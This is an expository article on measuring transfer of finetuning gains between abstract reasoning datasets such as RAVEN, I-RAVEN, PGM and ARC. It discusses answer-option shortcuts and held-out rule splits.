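# Do Finetuning Gains on Abstract Reasoning Datasets Transfer to Other Datasets?

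## Abstract reasoning datasets, finetuning and transfer

An abstract reasoning dataset is a collection of puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new case. Psychologists have used such puzzles in intelligence tests since the 1930s. Machine learning researchers adopted them because they require little outside knowledge. A solver mostly needs to be able to tell shapes apart, count and compare sizes.

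Finetuning means training an already trained model further on examples of one task. A model finetuned on one abstract reasoning dataset can score almost perfectly on new puzzles from that dataset but far worse on a second dataset that seems to need the same ability. Transfer is how much finetuning on the first dataset changes the model's score on the second.

A finetuned model may do worse on a second dataset for several reasons. It may have learned to rely on a pattern that the makers of the first dataset introduced and that the second lacks. It may have learned the right rule in too narrow a form. Or the second dataset may be harder. In *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks*, Barrett, Hill and colleagues (2018) trained a network on puzzles whose sizes and shades came from the lower half of the available range. One version of the network solved 93.6% of new puzzles from that half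 but only 15.5% of puzzles from the upper half, where guessing gives 12.5%. The network started from scratch, with no earlier training to build on, but its drop in accuracy leaves the same uncertainty about what it had learned.

### Three families of puzzles

The oldest family of abstract reasoning datasets is based on Progressive Matrices, a test the psychologist John Raven introduced in 1936. The solver sees a three-by-three grid of pictures with the bottom-right one missing, and picks the missing picture from a set of options, usually eight. *Deep Learning Methods for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (Małkiński and Mańdziuk, 2022) gives an example in which only one option satisfies all three rules: every row contains the same three shapes, the shapes within a row have the same size, and the shade of the third picture in a row equals the sum of the first two shades.

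Raven's hand-drawn matrices are too few to train a neural network, so researchers wrote programs that generate more. Barrett and colleagues built PGM (Procedurally Generated Matrices), which has 1.2 million training puzzles. Their program describes each puzzle by one to four triples of a relation, an object and an attribute. For instance, the triple "progression, shape, colour" produces a matrix in which the shade of the shapes rises step by step along the rows or columns. RAVEN, the other widely used dataset, has only 42,000 training puzzles but averages 6.29 rules per puzzle, against 1.37 in PGM, by Małkiński and Mańdziuk's count. A solver could find the right answer from RAVEN's original answer options alone. Both datasets' generators record each puzzle's rules, so an experimenter can leave a rule out of the training set and test on it afterwards.

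The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) consists of 1,000 tasks written by the AI researcher François Chollet, who published 800 of them. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each pair a "before" and an "after", and then a new "before" grid for which the solver must draw the "after". Grids have up to 30 by 30 cells in up to ten colours, and each task has two to seven demonstration pairs (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024, *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*). ConceptARC, a later collection in the same format (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023, *The ConceptARC Benchmark*), includes a task in which a grey line divides each grid into two halves. If the halves are identical, both appear in the output; if they differ, only the left one does. ARC tasks have no multiple-choice options, and one wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong. Scoring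 usually allows two attempts (pass@2), though some papers report the score for a single attempt (pass@1).

Letter-string analogies are the simplest to write down. If abcd changes to abce, what does ijkl change to? *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) reports that most people answer ijkm, though strictly there is no single correct answer. Douglas Hofstadter invented the format as a small-scale model of everyday analogy-making. Some of the puzzles require the solver to adapt the rule. *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (Mitchell, 2021) lists one in which abc changes to abd and the solver must do the same to xyz, but z has no successor.

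### Kinds of finetuning

Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Full finetuning starts from a trained model's weights and lets all of them change. This produces a second model as large as the first, which takes a lot of storage when the first has billions of weights.

Low-rank finetuning trains far fewer weights than full finetuning. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) freeze the original weights and train two thin matrices, B and A, beside each weight matrix W they adapt. The layer then computes with W + BA instead of W. The number of trained weights depends on the rank, which is the number of columns in B and rows in A. For a square W with 12,288 rows, which holds about 151 million weights, B and A together hold 49,152 at rank two.

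A third method freezes the network and changes only its input. *Input-Tuning* (2022) places a small trainable adapter between the input and a frozen language model. The adapter handles each token (a word or piece of a word) separately, so it is far too weak to do the task by itself, and the frozen model must do most of the computation. *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks* (Deliège, Beger and colleagues, 2026) applies a related method to Vision ARC, a network that treats ARC grids as images. Vision ARC has a task embedding for each puzzle, a learned vector of 512 numbers that tells the network which puzzle it is working on. Tuning only this vector solved 17% of the ARC evaluation tasks in two attempts. For those tasks, at least, the network must already have been able to carry out the transformation.

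Test-time training briefly finetunes a model on a puzzle's own demonstrations before the model answers it. Akyürek and colleagues hide one demonstration at a time and train the model to predict it from the others. They create more training examples by flipping, rotating and recolouring the grids, and they train a separate set of low-rank weights for each puzzle. On 80 ARC tasks, this raised the accuracy of a one-billion-parameter language model that had already been finetuned on other ARC-style puzzles from 5% to 29%.

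Test-time training makes transfer harder to measure, because the model trains on a little of the second dataset before it answers. A fair comparison applies the same test-time training to a model that never trained on the first dataset.

### Measuring transfer

Call the dataset used for training A and the other one B. Let b be the score of the untuned model on B, x its score on B after training on A, and y its score on B after training on B itself. Then

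transferred share = (x − b) / (y − b)

Suppose the untuned model solves 20% of B, training on A raises this to 35%, and training on B would have raised it to 80%. The share is the 15-point gain from training on A divided by the 60-point gain from training on B, or a quarter. A share of zero means that training on A didn't change performance on B, and a negative share means that it made performance worse. A share of one means that training on A was as good as training on B.

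The raw drop, the score on A minus the score on B, is a more obvious measure, but it is misleading whenever B is harder. For example, a model finetuned on A might reach 98% on A and improve from 15% to 40% on B, a raw drop of 58 points. If training on B would have raised its B score only to 42%, the transferred share is 25/27, or about 93%, so nearly all of the possible gain transferred. If training on B would have raised it to 95%, the share is 25/80, or about 31%.

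Raw score differences between datasets can be a misleading measure of transfer. Deliège and colleagues tested a single Vision ARC network, trained on the ARC training tasks, on three sets of puzzles with the usual test-time training. With two attempts per task, it solved 53.8% of ARC's own evaluation tasks, 32.5% of ConceptARC and 62.4% of Mini-ARC, another ARC-style collection. The Mini-ARC score is probably higher than the ARC score because Mini-ARC is easier for this network, not because the training carried over better to Mini-ARC than to ARC itself. Calculating the share of the training gain that transferred to ConceptARC would also require the same network's ConceptARC scores without the ARC training and after training on ConceptARC. Barrett and colleagues similarly warn that PGM's test sets may differ in difficulty, so absolute scores on them are not comparable.

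The formula corrects for difficulty that training on B cannot remove, but not for an extra skill that B needs and that training on B would supply. The dispute over letter strings concerned a case of this kind. Lewis and Mitchell reordered some letters of the alphabet, told the models the new order, and argued that a solver with a robust grasp of "next letter" should do about as well as before. On the simple problems people did, but the accuracy of the GPT models they tested fell sharply. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) suggests instead that the models failed because the reordered alphabet requires counting positions, which they do badly. When GPT-4 could run code to find the positions, it solved such problems at roughly the human level. These tests involved no finetuning, but a finetuned model could fail on B for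 the same reason, and the share would then be low even if the rule had transferred.

The share is unreliable when y is barely above b, because small errors in either number then change it greatly. Also, y depends on the amount of training on B, so the two training runs should be of similar size.

Some transfer also appears only when the model is trained further. *Slots, Transitions, Loops* (2026) describes a network trained first on ARC-1, the original ARC, and then on its harder successor, ARC-2. It learned ARC-2 faster than a network starting from scratch and reached a substantially higher validation accuracy. The experimenters had reset every parameter tied to an individual ARC-1 puzzle, so memorized puzzles cannot explain the gain. An ARC-2 score taken straight after the ARC-1 training, which is what x measures, would miss this benefit.

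### Rules, regularities and shortcuts

Deliège and colleagues define the rule of a grid puzzle as the deterministic procedure that maps every input in the puzzle to its output. People generally expect the rule to be expressible in words. A dataset regularity is a pattern in how the dataset was made, such as a fixed layout, a frequently used shape or a consistent way of constructing the wrong options. A shortcut is a way of getting right answers on the dataset without using the rule.

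If every puzzle in a letter-string training set follows the pattern of abcd changing to abce, a model could score 100% by ignoring the example pair and always moving the last letter one step forward. It would also score 100% on new puzzles from the same source, but it would fail if the first letter stepped back instead, as when bcde changes to acde. Testing it on such a puzzle would reveal the shortcut.

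Testing on a held-back portion of the same dataset offers weak protection against shortcuts. Developers usually split a collection at random into training and test puzzles, so both sets share whatever regularities the collection has. Moskvichev and colleagues point out that a shortcut can therefore produce high test accuracy and still fail elsewhere. In earlier work, they examined programs that beat human accuracy on RAVEN and concluded that these programs had not learned concepts that generalise. Barrett and colleagues note that people who prepare too much for an intelligence test can likewise learn tricks specific to that test.

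Accuracy can also understate how well a network infers rules, because an output with one wrong cell counts as a failure even if the network inferred the right rule. For most ARC-style datasets, nobody has published the rules behind the tasks. As Deliège and colleagues stress, this means one usually cannot tell whether a test task is in-distribution, with a rule of the kind seen in training, or out-of-distribution, with a new one.

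A network can learn something between the full rule and a plain shortcut. Barrett and colleagues use the example of a steady increase. A network might learn to recognize an increase in the number of shapes and in their size, but fail when their shade increases. This seems like more than a shortcut, since the network does track an increase, but it lacks the general idea that a person would apply to all three. How much transfer is needed to show that a network has learned a rule depends on how general one takes the rule to be. Even high transfer isn't conclusive, because A and B may share a regularity other than the rule.

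### Chollet's definition of intelligence

Chollet published ARC in 2019 along with a definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. He argued that a task score measures skill, which depends heavily on a system's prior knowledge and practice. With unlimited training data, experimenters can "buy" as much skill as they like, and the score then hides how well the system generalises on its own. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC competitions, gives the same reason for not treating skill at particular tasks as a proxy for intelligence.

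The argument is persuasive when applied to PGM. A network that solves Raven-style matrices after training on more than a million of them has done something quite different from a person who solves them on first seeing the format. With ARC, Chollet tried to make it harder to gain skill through practice by giving only a few demonstrations per task and keeping 200 tasks hidden. Developers can still generate thousands of practice puzzles in the ARC format, and Akyürek and colleagues finetuned their models on synthetic puzzles before any test-time training began.

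The definition concerns efficiency, however, and a model that needed a million examples may still have learned the rule. Its performance on puzzles from another source is better evidence of whether it did than the amount of training it needed. Transfer to a dataset that nobody trained for is harder to achieve just by adding training examples, provided the two datasets do not overlap, which needs checking. Deliège and colleagues found one ARC task that appears under different identifiers in the training set and the public evaluation set.

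## Choosing RAVEN answers without seeing the puzzle

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019) reported in *Learning Perceptual Inference by Contrasting* that their neural network, CoPINet, picked the right option in 91.42% of the RAVEN test puzzles, compared with 84.41% for people and 59.56% for the best earlier network. The same group had built the dataset.

CoPINet's most important new part was a contrast module. The network places each of the eight options in the gap and turns each completed matrix into a list of numbers, F(a) for option a. The module then replaces F(a) with

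F(a) − h(F(a₁) + F(a₂) + … + F(a₈))

where h is a small trained function that summarises what the eight completed matrices have in common. Subtracting this leaves mostly the differences between the options.

Zhang and colleagues tested the module's importance by removing it from a simplified version of the network. Accuracy on RAVEN fell from 86.16% to 20.75%, and they concluded that explicit contrasting is arguably crucial to reasoning in both machines and people. On PGM, the same removal lowered accuracy by only about nine points, from 51.04% to 42.10%. In hindsight, the difference suggests that a network could gain accuracy by comparing the answer options, particularly RAVEN's.

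Zhang and colleagues had guarded against a different shortcut, which is to choose an answer by its position among the options. WReN, the network that Barrett and colleagues designed for PGM, attaches a position label to every picture. Without the labels, its accuracy on PGM dropped from 77.94% to 49.10%, which Zhang and colleagues took as a sign that it had been relying on the options' positions. They built CoPINet so that shuffling the options could not affect its choice. But this does not stop a network from preferring the most typical option, because shuffling does not change which option is most typical.

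### How the wrong options gave away the right one

In 2020 Sheng Hu and four colleagues found that the most typical option in a RAVEN puzzle is usually the right one. Mitchell explains that this is because RAVEN's program made each of the seven wrong options by changing one attribute of the correct picture, such as the shape, size or shade.

Suppose k of the seven changes affect the size. The other 8 − k options, including the correct one, keep the correct size. In puzzles with a single shape per picture, each wrong size appears only once, because two options with the same wrong size would be identical. The correct size is therefore the most common unless all seven changes affect size. The same holds for every other attribute, so a solver can find the answer by taking the most common value of each.

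Gendron, Witbrock and colleagues (2023) rewrote RAVEN's single-shape puzzles as text, and later finetuned a language model on them. A puzzle printed in their paper, *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners*, shows how the method works. All eight options are hexagons turned to the same angle. Options A and B are white, one tiny and one giant. Options C to H are large and coloured red, orange, white, green, blue and yellow, in that order. The most common size is large, with six options, and the most common colour is white, with three. Only option E is both large and white, and it is the correct answer.

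That calculation did not use the matrix. A solver who reads the matrix finds lime squares in the first row, yellow circles in the second and white hexagons in the third. The first two rows each contain one medium, one large and one huge shape. The third has a medium and a huge hexagon, so a large one is missing. This also leads to E, so we cannot tell from a correct answer which method the solver used.

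Counting works even if the solver doesn't know what the attributes are. Gendron and colleagues also wrote the puzzle in a symbolic form, with four letters for each picture. Six of the eight options have D (a size) as their first letter, three have J (a colour) as their second, and all eight end in E and B. The most common letter in each position gives D, J, E, B, which is again the correct option.

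Tests written for people have a similar weakness. *Construction and Validation of the HeiQ* (Pallentin, Danner and Rummel, 2023) reports that counting the elements that recur among the options is enough to identify the right answer in about half the items of Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices. In the Wiener Matrizen-Test, people can solve 75% of the items without working out the rules. A network that learned from RAVEN to count recurring elements could, in principle, do well on half of a real Raven test, and the result would look like transferred reasoning.

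### Networks that see only the options

An answer-only baseline is a network trained on the answer options without the puzzle, and it measures how much the options reveal about the correct answer. Guessing would average 12.5% accuracy. Małkiński and Mańdziuk report that such a baseline reached 22.4% on PGM, so PGM's options also contain some information about the answer.

RAVEN's options reveal far more about the correct answer. Sheng Hu's team trained a ResNet, a standard image-recognition network, on the options without the matrices. Mitchell puts its accuracy at about 90%, while Małkiński and Mańdziuk list 71.9% for the ResNet and 94.2% for a CoPINet given only the options. Even the lower ResNet figure is well above the 53.4% that RAVEN's makers had obtained from a ResNet given the whole puzzle, though another group later got 77.2% with the same kind of network and input. The matrix seems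 to have helped these networks little.

In *The Scattering Compositional Learner*, Wu, Grosse and colleagues (2020) compared their own network, SCL, with CoPINet, which had an almost identical score on ordinary RAVEN. They blanked out all eight pictures in the matrix and left only the answer options. They also trained and tested both networks on a version of RAVEN with balanced options, which Sheng Hu's team had made to remove the flaw.

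| Network | RAVEN, matrix visible | RAVEN, matrix hidden | Balanced options, matrix visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoPINet | 91.4% | 95.0% | 46.3% |
| SCL | 91.6% | 12.2% | 95.0% |

CoPINet did slightly better, at 95.0%, when it could not see the puzzle. Wu and colleagues do not say whether they retrained the networks after blanking the matrices. If they did not, CoPINet must already have been choosing its answers almost entirely from the options. If they did, the result shows only that CoPINet can learn to answer from the options when it has no other information.

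With balanced options, CoPINet could gain little by comparing them, and it reached only 46.3% after training on the same number of puzzles. If it had solved 91% of the RAVEN puzzles by learning their rules, it should have done about as well here.

The balanced puzzles don't seem to be harder overall, since other networks scored higher on them than on the original RAVEN. SCL rose from 91.6% to 95.0%, WReN from 14.7% to 23.8%, and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads the pictures in sequence, from 13.1% to 18.9%. This is probably because RAVEN's wrong options are all near misses, whereas many of the balanced ones are wrong in several ways and so are easier to reject. At least half of CoPINet's original score therefore probably came from the flaw.

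CoPINet's 46.3% on the balanced puzzles is still far above chance, so it did learn something about the rules when it needed them to answer. The score doesn't measure transfer, because Wu and colleagues trained CoPINet from scratch on the balanced puzzles. It could well have scored lower on them if it had been trained only on RAVEN.

SCL fell to chance because it scores each option separately. It fills the gap with each option in turn, scores the eight completed matrices, and picks the one with the highest score. With the matrix blanked out, each score depends on one option alone, so SCL could not count how many of the other options shared that option's size or color. Its 91.6% on RAVEN must have come from using the matrices.

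SCL could still have achieved that result by finding a shortcut in the matrices instead of learning the intended rules. There is some evidence that it at least picked out the right attributes. Wu and colleagues found a single unit in SCL whose output varies almost perfectly linearly with the size of a shape, even though the network was trained without size labels.

### Balancing the options

The repaired dataset was first called Balanced-RAVEN and later I-RAVEN, short for Impartial-RAVEN. It keeps RAVEN's matrices but replaces the answer options, using what Małkiński and Mańdziuk describe as an iterative tree-based method.

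A tree can balance a set of options by changing one attribute at a time. Suppose the correct picture is a large white hexagon. The first step adds a tiny version, and the second adds a red version of each, which gives four pictures. The third adds a copy of each of the four with a circle in place of the hexagon. Of the eight options, four are large and four tiny, four are white and four red, and four are hexagons and four circles. Taking the most common value therefore produces a tie on every attribute.

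The right answer no longer stands out in any other way either. In RAVEN, it differed from each of the seven wrong options by one change, while two wrong options often differed from each other by two. In the balanced set, every option differs from three others by one change, from another three by two, and from the last by three. A solver who sees only the options therefore has to guess.

With balanced options, accuracy also reflects partial knowledge of the rules. In the example, a solver who works out only the size rule can rule out four options and, by guessing among the rest, will be right a quarter of the time. One who works out two of the three rules will be right half the time. CoPINet may score 46.3% because it has learned only some of the rules, or has learned them unreliably, but other explanations also fit.

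I-RAVEN fixed the flaw almost completely. Małkiński and Mańdziuk report that the answer-only ResNet's accuracy fell from 71.9% on RAVEN to 12.2% on I-RAVEN, and the answer-only CoPINet's from 94.2% to 14.2%. CoPINet's score on I-RAVEN is less than two points above chance, so a faint regularity may remain. RAVEN-FAIR, another corrected version of RAVEN, was less effective. An answer-only ResNet still scored 17.2% on it, so Małkiński and Mańdziuk recommend I-RAVEN.

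Pallentin and colleagues used the same principle in their matrices test for people. If an item has two rules, equal numbers of wrong options follow only the first rule, only the second, and neither. A person's wrong choice therefore also shows which of the rules they understood.

The checks on I-RAVEN used networks trained on the options, which matters because a check without such training can miss much of what the options give away. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) gave a language model with four billion parameters only the options from MMLU-Pro, a ten-option exam benchmark. The model chose correctly 23% of the time without any training on such questions and 41% after finetuning on the options, against 10% for guessing. GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up subset of an older benchmark, had looked better than the original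 when its makers only prompted models without the question. After finetuning on the options, however, the answer-only model scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on the original.

The problem also affects image benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions about images with ten options each, a finetuned model reached 51% without seeing the image or the question. An answer-only score shows that a shortcut exists, but Chandak and colleagues point out that a model that sees the whole question won't necessarily use it. To test whether a particular model depends on the shortcut, researchers have to change the options or hide the question and test that same model again, as Wu and colleagues did.

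### Mitchell's objection to long training

In 2021, Mitchell thought the problem went beyond the faulty answer options. People do not need to practise at length before taking a Raven test, and if they did, it would no longer measure their general intelligence. The test is useful because people acquire the skills for it by making abstractions and analogies in ordinary life, whereas a network trained on tens of thousands of matrices acquires its skill from the test itself. She therefore thought it unclear whether such networks bring machines any closer to a general ability for abstraction. She added that the networks that do well after such training "are unable to transfer any of these skills to any other task".

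Zhang and colleagues, who designed CoPINet, had already conceded that the comparison with people was "inherently unfair", because the people had no such intensive training. They also wrote that researchers had turned Raven's matrices from a transfer problem into a learning problem, which contradicted the original reason for using them.

Mitchell was right to doubt what the high scores on RAVEN meant, but some networks reached them by using the matrix. SCL did as well on RAVEN as CoPINet without depending on the answer options, and it kept its accuracy when the options were balanced. Its high scores on combinations of rules and attributes left out of its training also suggest that it used the matrix.

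Her point about practice, which is much like Chollet's, still holds. SCL reached 95.0% after up to 300 passes through its training puzzles, so the score is weak evidence that it could solve an unfamiliar kind of puzzle.

Her factual claim about transfer is too strong as worded. Małkiński and Mańdziuk describe an earlier system, DeepIQ, which Mańdziuk and Żychowski trained on Raven-style matrices and then applied to odd-one-out puzzles, where the solver has to find the shape that does not belong. The transfer was limited, because the new puzzles looked much like the old ones and DeepIQ has a scoring component that its designers could adjust to the new task. SCL's scores on RAVEN and I-RAVEN provide no evidence about even this limited kind of transfer, because the two datasets use the same matrices and differ only in their answer options.

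## Raven's matrices with rules held out

A network that does well on I-RAVEN has to use the matrix, because the balanced answer options alone reveal almost nothing about which one is correct. But it may have learned each rule only for the attributes that followed that rule in training. Researchers check for this by leaving some pairings of rule and attribute out of the training puzzles and then testing the network on those pairings.

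### PGM's held-out splits

Barrett and colleagues designed PGM for such tests. They made eight versions of the dataset, called splits, each with its own training, validation and test puzzles. The validation puzzles are new to the network but follow the same restrictions as the training puzzles. In every split except the neutral one, each test puzzle contains something that the training puzzles lack.

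The table shows scores for a version of WReN that Barrett and colleagues also trained to name the relations, objects and attributes in each puzzle. PGM has 29 possible triples of relation, object and attribute, and the objects are either shapes or lines.

| Split | Missing from the training puzzles | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Nothing | 77.2% | 76.9% |
| Interpolation | Every second size and shade | 92.3% | 67.4% |
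| Triple pairs | 40 of 400 pairs of triples | 74.5% | 56.3% |
| Attribute pairs | 4 of 20 pairs of attributes | 73.4% | 51.7% |
| Triples | 7 of the 29 triples | 80.0% | 20.1% |
| Line type | Any rule about the type of line | 78.1% | 16.4% |
| Extrapolation | The upper half of sizes and shades | 93.6% | 15.5% |
| Shape colour | Any rule about the colour of shapes | 85.2% | 13.0% |

WReN still solved more than half of the puzzles that combined familiar triples in new ways. When a triple was new, its accuracy fell close to the 12.5% expected from guessing. In the shape-colour split, the training puzzles included rules about the colour of lines and the size of shapes, but WReN could not apply those rules to the colour of shapes. Barrett and colleagues point out that a person who could apply a relation to the colour of lines could almost certainly apply it to the colour of shapes.

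After training on the neutral split without the naming task, WReN solved 58.9% of the puzzles with a single colour rule, so colour rules are not too hard for it in general.

Learning the training puzzles better did not help either. The naming task raised WReN's validation score in the shape-colour split from 59.1% to 85.2%, but its test score only from 12.5% to 13.0%. In their survey, Małkiński and Mańdziuk list a version of SCL that scored 98.3% in validation and 12.6% in the test. The same version scored 79.6% on new pairs of attributes, so it recombined triples from the training puzzles well.

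The way PGM was built may explain part of this failure. When no rule governs an attribute, the generator either keeps it the same throughout the matrix or varies it at random as a distraction. The training puzzles of the shape-colour split therefore reward a network for ignoring the colour of shapes, which the test puzzles then require it to use. A network that had learned the rules in a fairly general form could still fail because it had also learned to ignore that attribute.

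PGM also takes a lot of computation to use, with 1.42 million puzzles in each split. Only nine of the 32 methods in the survey's table had results for all eight splits.

### How A-I-RAVEN holds out a rule

In *A-I-RAVEN and I-RAVEN-Mesh*, Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2024) applied this kind of test to the much smaller I-RAVEN. Their first dataset, Attributeless-I-RAVEN (A-I-RAVEN), restricts which rules certain attributes can follow in training.

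I-RAVEN has five attributes: the position, number, type, size and colour of the shapes. Each can follow one of four rules. "Constant" keeps the attribute the same along a row, and "progression" changes it in regular steps. "Arithmetic" makes the third picture's value the sum or difference of the first two. "Distribute three" uses the same three values in every row, in varying order.

Let R(a, s) be the set of rules that attribute a may follow in part s of the dataset, where s is training, validation or test. In I-RAVEN, R(a, s) always contains all four rules. For A-I-RAVEN, Małkiński and Mańdziuk choose a set A\* of held-out attributes and give each of them a single training rule, r\*(a). Then:

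- R(a, s) = {r\*(a)} if a is in A\* and s is training or validation
- R(a, s) = all the rules except r\*(a) if a is in A\* and s is test
- R(a, s) = all four rules if a is not in A\*

If type is held out and its training rule is constant, each row of a training puzzle contains only one type of shape, such as three squares, while size and colour may follow any rule. In a test puzzle, a row might go from triangle to square to pentagon. The training puzzles include all these shapes, as well as progressions in size and colour, but no progressions in type.

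The dataset has ten such regimes. Four hold out a single attribute, which follows the constant rule in training. Position and number count as one attribute because adding a shape also changes which positions are filled. Three regimes hold out a pair of attributes. The last three hold out colour again, but with progression, arithmetic or distribute three as its training rule.

Małkiński and Mańdziuk trained 13 networks from scratch in each regime, using 42,000 puzzles for training, 14,000 for validation and 14,000 for testing. They averaged the results over three random seeds. They used the same training settings for every network instead of tuning each one, so most scored lower on ordinary I-RAVEN than their designers had reported. SCL, for instance, reached 83.4%, compared with the reported 95.0%.

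### What the networks learned about the held-out attribute

SCL had the highest average score across the ten regimes, 56.3%, and DRNet, a much larger network, came second with 54.8%.

| Held out (training rule: constant) | SCL, validation | SCL, test | DRNet, validation | DRNet, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (I-RAVEN) | 83.0% | 83.4% | 90.8% | 90.9% |
| Position and number | 94.7% | 76.7% | 97.8% | 77.5% |
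| Size | 94.0% | 65.6% | 93.1% | 54.3% |
| Colour | 84.4% | 65.1% | 95.4% | 70.0% |
| Type | 95.9% | 49.5% | 93.9% | 44.3% |
| Colour and size | 94.2% | 40.8% | 95.9% | 38.3% |
| Size and type | 97.2% | 33.5% | 95.6% | 31.6% |
| Colour and type | 96.4% | 32.0% | 96.0% | 29.5% |

Validation scores stay high because the validation puzzles have the same restriction as the training puzzles. If type is constant in all of them, a network can always get the type right by choosing an option whose shape matches the rest of the row. The restriction also makes the puzzles easier, which is probably why SCL's validation score rose from 83.0% on I-RAVEN to 95.9% with type held out.

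The test puzzles are harder because the held-out attribute never follows the constant rule in them, but this cannot account for most of the drop. Suppose type is constant in a quarter of I-RAVEN's test puzzles and SCL solves all of those. To reach 83.4% overall, it must solve about 78% of the others. With type held out, it solved only 49.5%.

Even 49.5%, though far above chance, may overstate how much carried over, because the other attributes still follow familiar rules. In a puzzle with one shape per picture, a solver who knows the size and colour rules but not the type rule can still score 50% on the balanced options. Małkiński and Mańdziuk give separate scores for this layout, and none of the 13 networks reached 50% on it with type held out. SCL scored 47.5%. With both colour and type held out, a solver who knew only the size rule would score 25%, and SCL scored 25.9%.

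This comparison gives little sign that SCL could apply its rules to type. It did better with the other attributes, scoring 66.2% with size held out and 71.3% with colour held out in the single-shape layout. It therefore seems to have applied some rules to attributes that had never followed them in training.

A network could also score near 50% by applying the new rule correctly in some puzzles and choosing a shape that matches the row in others. The second tendency can be strong. With type held out, MRNet, another of the 13 networks, solved 93.0% of the validation puzzles but only 2.7% of the single-shape test puzzles. That is far below chance, so MRNet must have been systematically rejecting the right answer. It had probably learned that shapes in a row always match, which was true of every puzzle in its training set. Counting how often the other networks pick the option that is wrong only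 in its shape would show how far they share this tendency.

SCL's 76.7% with position held out needs a similar correction. In four of I-RAVEN's seven layouts, the shapes cannot change position, so holding out position makes no difference. SCL scored between 93% and 99% on those four. On the other three, which have grids of shapes whose positions can vary, it averaged about 52%, compared with 75% on the same layouts in ordinary I-RAVEN.

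Networks that had learned a single rule for colour, whichever rule that was, did worse when colour followed another, although they had practised the other rules on size and type. The best test score was 75.6% when colour always followed a progression in training, 70.0% when it was constant, 66.7% with arithmetic and 65.7% with distribute three.

SCL's structure may explain why it did best with size and with type held out. According to Małkiński and Mańdziuk's survey, SCL splits its internal description of a picture into groups and applies the same small network to each group. If colour and size end up in different groups, the network can also apply what it learns about progressions in colour to size. The score of PrAE, which combines a neural network with symbolic reasoning, fell even less when colour had always followed a progression, from 65.1% in validation to 62.3% in the test. But PrAE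 trained poorly under the common settings and scored only 19.5% on ordinary I-RAVEN, so its small drop is hard to interpret.

### Learning a new element after I-RAVEN

The second dataset, I-RAVEN-Mesh, measures how quickly a network learns something new. Małkiński and Mańdziuk drew one to twelve lines over each picture of an I-RAVEN puzzle, along the edges of a two-by-two grid. Either the number or the position of the lines follows one of the four rules. For example, the number might rise from two to four to six, or the pattern might turn by 90 degrees from one picture to the next. At least one wrong option differs from the right answer only in its lines, so a network that ignores the lines can solve at most half the puzzles.

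They then compared networks trained only on I-RAVEN-Mesh with networks first trained on all of I-RAVEN. They used the full I-RAVEN-Mesh training set and smaller fractions of it, down to 1/64, or about 656 puzzles.

| Network | 1/64 of the puzzles, from scratch | 1/64, after I-RAVEN | All puzzles, from scratch | All, after I-RAVEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRNet | 26.1% | 76.7% | 83.9% | 92.9% |
| SCL | 38.8% | 73.6% | 80.9% | 86.8% |
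| STSN | 17.5% | 47.1% | 48.7% | 67.5% |
| PredRNet | 35.5% | 58.9% | 59.2% | 79.7% |
| RelBase | 41.6% | 52.9% | 84.9% | 91.6% |
| CoPINet | 28.0% | 38.9% | 41.1% | 43.0% |
| CPCNet | 46.1% | 56.2% | 66.6% | 69.3% |
| SRAN | 49.2% | 58.0% | 57.8% | 62.1% |
| MRNet | 51.1% | 39.0% | 79.5% | 71.2% |

With 1/64 of the puzzles (656), training on I-RAVEN first raised DRNet's score by 50.6 points and SCL's by 34.8. DRNet scored slightly higher this way than it did from scratch with 10,500 puzzles. Both networks scored well above 50%, so they must have learned a good deal about the lines from very few examples.

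Four other networks improved by about 9 to 11 points, and a fifth, MRNet, lost 12. MRNet did worse at every training size when it was first trained on I-RAVEN, even though it scored 86.7% on I-RAVEN itself, higher than SCL. A high score on the first dataset therefore did not guarantee faster learning on the second.

A network's scores on A-I-RAVEN also didn't predict how much it would gain. RelBase and DRNet scored within about three points of each other on I-RAVEN and in all four regimes with a single held-out attribute, but on I-RAVEN-Mesh RelBase gained only about 11 points while DRNet gained 50.6. Part of the difference comes from DRNet's lower starting point, since it scored 15 points below RelBase when both were trained from scratch. But when both were trained on I-RAVEN first, DRNet scored 24 points higher.

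I-RAVEN and I-RAVEN-Mesh have the same shapes, layouts and basic rules, so transfer between them is a fairly easy case. PGM and RAVEN have less in common. Both have progressions, and PGM's "consistent union" resembles "distribute three", but PGM also has logical relations such as XOR, and its lines have no counterpart in RAVEN. None of these experiments trained a network on PGM and tested it on RAVEN, or the reverse. SCL scores well on both, but it was trained separately on each, so its scores are not evidence of transfer.

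### Why a network can fail at first and still learn quickly

The two results are compatible partly because they involve different changes. Almost everything a network learns from I-RAVEN remains true in I-RAVEN-Mesh, so it only has to learn about the added lines. In A-I-RAVEN, a network learns something about the held-out attribute during training that is false in the test. Małkiński and Mańdziuk did not test the I-RAVEN networks on I-RAVEN-Mesh before training them further, and they did not train the A-I-RAVEN networks further after those networks failed. We therefore don't know whether the A-I-RAVEN networks could quickly learn to apply their rules to type.

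A result from image classification suggests they could. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a classifier on pictures in which waterbirds always appeared in front of water and landbirds in front of land. Its accuracy on the worst-scoring combination was 38.4% when the test pictures mixed birds and backgrounds freely, and 94% when the backgrounds were replaced with plain grey. The network had learned to recognise the birds but gave too much weight to the background.

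In such cases, retraining only the last layer on a small set of pictures without the misleading pattern can correct the weighting. In another experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues paired an easy image with a harder one so that either one predicted the answer during training. The networks relied entirely on the easy image and scored 0% when the two conflicted. But in two of the three datasets, a simple classifier could still identify the harder image from the networks' internal features with high accuracy.

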